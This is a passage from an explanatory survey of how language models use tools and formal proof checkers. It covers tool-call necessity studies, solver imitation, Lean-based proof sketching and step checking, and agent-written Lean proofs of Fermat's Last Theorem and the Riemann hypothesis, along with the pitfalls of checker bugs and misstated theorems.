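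*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) defines the need for a tool separately for each model. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B made needless calls in 38.2 percent of cases, while Llama-3.2-3B skipped a needed call in 39.0 percent. The more common error can also change with the subject. On a set of factual questions, Qwen3-8B skipped needed calls more often than it made needless ones.

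Models can misjudge when to use even a calculator, whose output is always correct. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) found that several models used one for nearly every arithmetic problem, including problems where it made no difference or lowered accuracy. On another task, GPT-5.5 made unnecessary calls and missed useful ones.

Prompts that discourage tool use can suppress needed calls along with unnecessary ones. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), such prompts reduced calls on hard tasks as well as easy ones. Asking models to reason before acting also suppressed needed calls. With that prompt, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5 to 31.2 percent, and the model often wrote that it would call a tool but then did not produce a valid call.

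### Imitating a solver

A model can also learn to write out a solver's steps itself instead of calling the solver. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2023) built LoGiPT this way in *Language Models can be Logical Solvers* because small models wrote many invalid formulas. Only 17 percent of Vicuna-13B's ProofWriter translations ran.

Feng and colleagues changed the source code of Pyke, the logic programming solver that Logic-LM also uses, so that it printed every step. GPT-4 translated the training problems, Pyke solved them, and the printed steps became training data. For a problem in which Dave is furry and blue, the steps look roughly like this:

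```
Use rule 1: Furry(x) → Quiet(x)
x = Dave
New fact: Quiet(Dave)
Use rule 3: Blue(x) ∧ Quiet(x) → Green(x)
x = Dave
New fact: Green(Dave)
```

After training, a 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama model wrote the facts, rules and deductions itself and then judged the given statement. It scored 89.5 percent on ProofWriter, about 10 points above GPT-4 with Logic-LM. On PrOntoQA it scored 95.6 percent, above GPT-4 with Logic-LM but below GPT-4 with chain-of-thought.

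LoGiPT was trained on more than 41,000 ProofWriter examples, whereas GPT-4 saw only a few in its prompt, so the scores don't show that imitating a solver is better in general. With imitation, an invalid formula no longer stops the system, but the system loses the solver's guarantee that rules are applied correctly. The model can also still misread the problem when it writes down the facts.

Training on program runs applies the same idea to ordinary code. The models in the self-execution study described earlier learned to predict what programs return, which ReTool and ToRL do not train models to do. CodeI/O (2025) trains models to predict code outputs as a way to teach reasoning more generally.

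### Code in the work of agents

Agents are systems in which a model takes a series of actions to complete a task. Coding agents run programs, read the errors and test results, and revise the code, following the same loop as tool-integrated reasoning. A program can also call other tools. To find out when a company's annual reports mention a product recall, an agent could write:

```
found = []
for year in range(2015, 2026):
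    for page in search(f"annual report {year}"):
        if "recall" in page.text:
            found.append((year, page.title))
print(found)
```

The program makes eleven searches and goes through every page, but the model reads only the short list at the end. The same method works for a document too long for the model to read at once, because the text stays in a file or variable and the program prints only the relevant passages. Lin and Xu extend their argument about length to such cases. They propose informally that a method needing more storage than the model's context provides can become feasible when a tool holds the data. Their experiments cover only Python in mathematics.

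A tool call doesn't prove that the tool helped. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines Thyme and DeepEyesV2, two agents that write code to edit images or do calculations while answering questions about pictures. In one example, an agent asked to identify a glove's material wrote code that only reloaded and displayed the original picture, and a model without tools answered correctly.

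Guo and colleagues compared each agent with the same agent forbidden to use code, and with a separate model trained only in text. At least one of these two alternatives solved 93.2 percent of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, and 96.0 percent of those that Thyme solved with tools. These figures probably overstate the overlap, because the alternatives had two chances to solve each problem and the agent had one. But average scores with and without tools were also similar, and using code did not save tokens.

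When each tool's output was replaced with a blank but the call was kept, DeepEyesV2 still agreed with its normal results, right or wrong, in 90.0 percent of cases on questions about everyday scenes. Removing the call and keeping the output lowered the agreement to 82.8 percent. For this agent, writing a call seems to have mattered more than what the call returned.

Accuracy scores alone can't separate a model that skips a necessary tool call from one that makes the call and ignores the result. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests for both failures with 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In some tasks, the tool returns a value that the model would not guess, so the answer shows whether the model used it. In others, the same tools are available but unnecessary. The best of 19 models used its tools correctly in 86.33 percent of cases. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B,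 which are about the same size, differed by 89 points in accuracy on the tasks that needed no tool, and Llama tended to call a tool whether or not it needed one.

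## What does a proof checker add when the intermediate step is a formal proof?

An interpreter or a solver produces the answer, while a proof checker such as Lean only accepts or rejects a finished proof, so the model has to find the whole argument itself.

Here is a three-line theorem and proof, adapted from an example in a university course, *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean*:

```
theorem detach (Rain Wet : Prop) : (Rain → Wet) → Rain → Wet := by
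  intro rule rain
  exact rule rain
```

The first line states the theorem that, for any two statements Rain and Wet, if Rain implies Wet and Rain is true, then Wet is true. The second line names the two assumptions, `rule` for "Rain implies Wet" and `rain` for Rain. Lean treats a proof of "Rain implies Wet" as a function that turns a proof of Rain into a proof of Wet, so the third line applies `rule` to `rain` to get a proof of Wet.

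Commands like `intro` and `exact`, known as tactics, only build an expression, in this case `fun rule rain => rule rain`. A small program called the kernel then checks that the expression is a proof of the stated theorem. According to Lean's documentation, this is why bugs in tactics don't threaten the soundness of the whole system. Nonsense written by a language model is also harmless as long as the kernel rejects the faulty expression. SATLM, by contrast, relies on all of Z3's search being correct.

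Mia's purchase also fits into three lines:

```
theorem notebooks (p n : Int) (items : p + n = 12)
    (cost : 3 * p + 5 * n = 46) : n = 5 := by
  omega
```

The tactic `omega` settles linear problems over whole numbers, so the model doesn't have to write out the algebra. But the model must still supply the answer, because the 5 is part of the theorem.

### Sketches with gaps

A formal proof has to include details that mathematicians usually skip, which makes it hard to write in a single attempt. *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (Jiang, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) divides the task into three steps. First, a person or a language model drafts a proof in ordinary language. Codex then turns the draft into a formal outline that states the intermediate claims but leaves out their proofs. Finally, automated provers try to prove each claim.

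One of their problems is to show that 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 for every real number a. The draft starts from the fact that (a - 5/28)² can't be negative. Multiplying it by 28 gives 28a² - 10a + 25/28, which can't be negative either, and since 25/28 is less than 1, the claim follows. They used the proof checker Isabelle, but a shortened outline in Lean could look like this:

```
theorem quadratic (a : ℝ) : 10 * a ≤ 28 * a^2 + 1 := by
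  have square : 0 ≤ (a - 5/28)^2 := by sorry
  have scaled : 0 ≤ 28 * a^2 - 10 * a + 25/28 := by sorry
  sorry
```

Each `sorry` marks a gap. Lean can check the outline with the gaps in place, but a finished proof must not contain any.

Jiang and colleagues filled the gaps with eleven standard tactics and Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that calls several automated provers, including Z3. They evaluated the method on the 244 test problems in miniF2F, a set of competition problems with formal statements.

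| Method | Problems proved (%) |
|---|---|
| Automated provers alone | 20.9 |
| Full method, human drafts | 39.3 |
| Full method, drafts by a 540-billion-parameter model | 38.9 |
| Without drafts | 34.0 |
| Without automated provers for the gaps | 30.3 |

Both the drafts and the provers helped, and the provers helped more. Drafts written by the large model worked about as well as drafts written by a person. A draft doesn't have to be correct, because it only has to lead to a useful outline, and Isabelle checks the final proof.

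### Blueprints and error messages

Newer systems also return Lean's error messages to the model. In an example from *OProver* (2026), the model used the tactic `decide` on something that wasn't a statement. Lean reported the mismatch, and the model removed the faulty lines in the next round. This restored an outline that Lean could process, though the proof was still incomplete. *MerLean-Prover* (2026) lets the model leave gaps while it works, but counts a theorem as solved only if no gaps or added axioms remain and the original statement is unchanged.

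A proof checker's error messages help fix a faulty line but not a bad plan. *Hilbert* (2025) splits a theorem into smaller goals, has a model judge whether they are true, and splits the difficult ones again. In *Goedel-Architect*, Chung, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue that this kind of splitting can get stuck on an unproductive strategy. Their system can revise the whole plan.

A language model first writes a blueprint, a Lean file with all the definitions and lemmas (intermediate theorems) that lead to the target. The lemmas have no proofs yet, but each one lists the others that its proof may use. Provers then work on all the lemmas in parallel. Each prover is a language model that can call Lean and search Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

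When a prover fails, it reports why. If it has found a counterexample, it can prove the lemma false, and another model then corrects or drops the lemma. If the lemma seems true but too hard, that model breaks it into smaller ones. Finished lemmas stay in place, and the provers try again.

PutnamBench contains 672 problems from an American university competition. Goedel-Architect solved 200 of them with its first blueprint and 508 in total, or 75.6 percent, after up to 16 revisions. Hilbert solved 70.0 percent with many more attempts per problem. Chung and colleagues spent $294 in total, and they estimate that a single run of Hilbert cost about $163,000. Much of that difference must come from the models, since Hilbert used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Goedel-Architect used the much cheaper DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

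Drafts in ordinary language still contribute to these results. With these drafts and up to four attempts per problem, the system solved 88.8 percent of PutnamBench, although the extra attempts probably explain some of the gain. It also solved three of the six problems in the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, held after the models' training cutoff, but needed a draft from Gemini 3.1 Pro for each.

Goedel-Architect also solved 242 of the 244 miniF2F problems without drafts. These benchmarks all supply the formal statement, so the scores measure how well a system proves theorems, not how well it translates them into a formal language.

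### Checking a chain-of-thought step by step

*Safe* (Liu, Yuan et al., 2025) uses Lean to check ordinary chain-of-thought. GPT-4o translates each step into a small theorem. If a step rewrites an inequality, for example, the old inequality becomes the assumption and the new one becomes the claim. A language model trained to write Lean proofs then tries up to 16 times to prove the theorem.

Liu and colleagues collected 30,809 translated steps from solutions to competition problems, and the prover succeeded on 81.2 percent of them. GPT-4o needed only 1.02 attempts per step on average. The 81.2 percent covers only translated steps. GPT-4o could skip steps that only repeat or summarize, as well as steps that are hard to express in Lean, which are more common in geometry and combinatorics.

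A step may be correct even if no proof is found, because the translation may be faulty or the prover too weak. Liu and colleagues therefore give each step one of four labels: no check needed, no translation, proved, or not proved. A tiny neural network turns the sequence of labels into a score. Safe combines this score with one from a reward model, a language model trained to judge written solutions, and picks the highest-scoring of five solutions. The table gives percent accuracy on 500 high-school competition problems.

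| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o | DeepSeekMath 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 49.1 | 76.9 | 40.8 |
| Most common answer of five | 50.5 | 78.9 | 39.3 |
| Lean labels alone | 55.1 | 78.9 | 48.2 |
| Best single reward model | 58.1 | 79.8 | 49.7 |
| Best pair of reward models | 59.6 | 79.8 | 50.1 |
| Safe | 60.0 | 80.4 | 52.4 |

The Lean labels alone do surprisingly well, given that the small network never reads the solutions. But most of Safe's gain over a single solution comes from choosing among five solutions, which reward models also do well. Safe beats the best pair of reward models by 0.4 to 2.3 points, or about 2 to 12 problems, and needs roughly four to eight times as many model calls as a reward model that judges steps.

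Even when a system proves a translated statement, the statement may be trivial or fail to capture the original problem. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) examined 314 statements that a system had translated and proved. About 23 percent were trivial, of the form X = X, while 73.6 percent were true and not trivial. One person reviewed a sample of 45, which led to an estimate that only about 43 percent of all 314 captured the original problem. Many of the others stated a true but irrelevant fact.

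### Fermat's Last Theorem

In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of Claude agents wrote the proof in Lean in 11 days, following a simplified version of the argument in Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof from 1995. A researcher only occasionally told them what to work on next. The Lean proof has 13 million lines and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems.

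The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together well. The project succeeded after Anthropic moved it to the Prove2Me platform (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *Prove2Me*). The platform stores each theorem's statement separately from its proof, and nobody can change a statement after publication. An agent can prove a theorem using other theorems that nobody has proved yet. Those become separate tasks, and the first theorem counts as proved once all of them are.

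This extends the sketch method to a team of agents. An agent can use another agent's lemma without reading its proof, because the lemma's statement is exact and Lean checks the proof. If the agents had written in ordinary language, someone would have had to read thousands of proofs to know which to trust.

The mathematical ideas came from Wiles and his successors. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalize the same theorem, said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result.

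### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, had no earlier proof for a model to follow. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the Lean community blog. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports further checks, including one with a second kernel written by a different group. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines with the same theorem statements. Rubinstein ran it through six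 kernels, and all accepted it.

Understanding the proof takes longer than checking it. Rubinstein is writing a guide for human readers with the help of several AI models, and the November 22 draft has 265 pages. The draft reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't yet prove.

Lean may also help a model find new results. Anthropic reports that Claude seems to use partial Lean proofs to test its ideas, much as it uses numerical simulations. This observation comes from several projects rather than a comparison of the same model with and without Lean, so it doesn't show how much Lean contributed to the results.

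### Checking the checker

The code editor shows two blue check marks next to a theorem when Lean accepts its proof. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the security company produced these marks for a fake proof a few lines long. When a program requested one character at an enormous position in a text, Lean's logical definition returned an empty text, while the compiled code returned the whole text. The two results contradicted each other, and Lean could derive any theorem from that contradiction.

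The fake proof used a tactic that runs compiled code and trusts the result, so a reader has to trust the compiler as well as the kernel, which had no error. Lean records this as an extra axiom, and a command that lists a proof's axioms revealed it. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days. The proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis use only Lean's three standard axioms.

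The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends stricter checks for untrusted proofs, including AI-generated proofs nobody has reviewed. The strictest uses a tool called comparator. A person writes the theorem's statement in a separate file, and comparator builds the proof in an isolated environment, runs it through the kernel and confirms that it proves exactly that statement. But comparator can't check whether the person wrote the right statement.

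### The intended theorem

A proof can be valid while the theorem is not the one its author meant. Consider this version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
theorem fermat (a b c n : Nat) (h : n > 2) (k : n < 2) :
    a^n + b^n ≠ c^n := by
  omega
```

No number is both greater and less than 2, so the assumptions contradict each other and Lean accepts a trivial proof. The mistake is obvious here, but it may not be in a long statement with many definitions.

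Agents sometimes catch misstated theorems. On Prove2Me, agents worked on the Sensitivity Conjecture, a result about networks that Hao Huang proved in 2019. One agent based part of the proof on the theorem `gotsman_linial`, whose formal version lacked a boundary condition. Another agent proved that this version was false. The first agent added the condition and used the corrected theorem to complete that part of the proof. Chen and colleagues could see the mistake because the misstated theorem was false. If the missing condition had only made the theorem weaker, the checker would have accepted a proof of it.

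A false formal statement can go unnoticed if nobody tries to prove it. *Fyan* (2026) found a Lean statement in a benchmark that was false because it omitted the condition that a domain is connected, meaning all in one piece. The benchmark had labeled the statement as matching the original text. Connectedness matters, for example, when a function has zero slope everywhere. Such a function is constant on a single interval but can have different values on two separate intervals.

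*Fyan* then applied a stricter standard, under which a formal statement may differ from the text only in ways a reader sees at a glance. By that standard, 56 statements that the benchmark had accepted did not match the text. A language model that compared each statement directly with the text still accepted 48 of them. For each of three methods, *FormalEvolve* (2026) manually reviewed 50 statements that an automated judge had approved and found 42 or 43 of them faithful.

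For the two famous theorems of 2026, it was unusually easy to check that the formal statements were the intended ones. Mathlib already contained statements of both, and a comparator confirmed that the proofs matched them. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof appeared, so nobody could have adapted it to suit the proof. But a new research result may need many new definitions, and a mistake in any of them can change the meaning of the theorem.

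In Prove2Me, people review only the main theorem, its definitions and a few important lemmas, while agents freely add thousands of others. A misstated lemma from an agent can waste time, but it can't make the main theorem wrong, because Lean still has to accept every proof that the theorem depends on.

Reviewers don't need to know Lean, because an agent translates each formal statement back into ordinary mathematics. This is similar to claimcheck, except that a person compares the translation with the original. For one problem posed by Paul Erdős, the agent noted that the formal statement didn't require n to be at least 3, so it also covered n = 0. The reviewer then has to decide whether the original was meant to cover that case.
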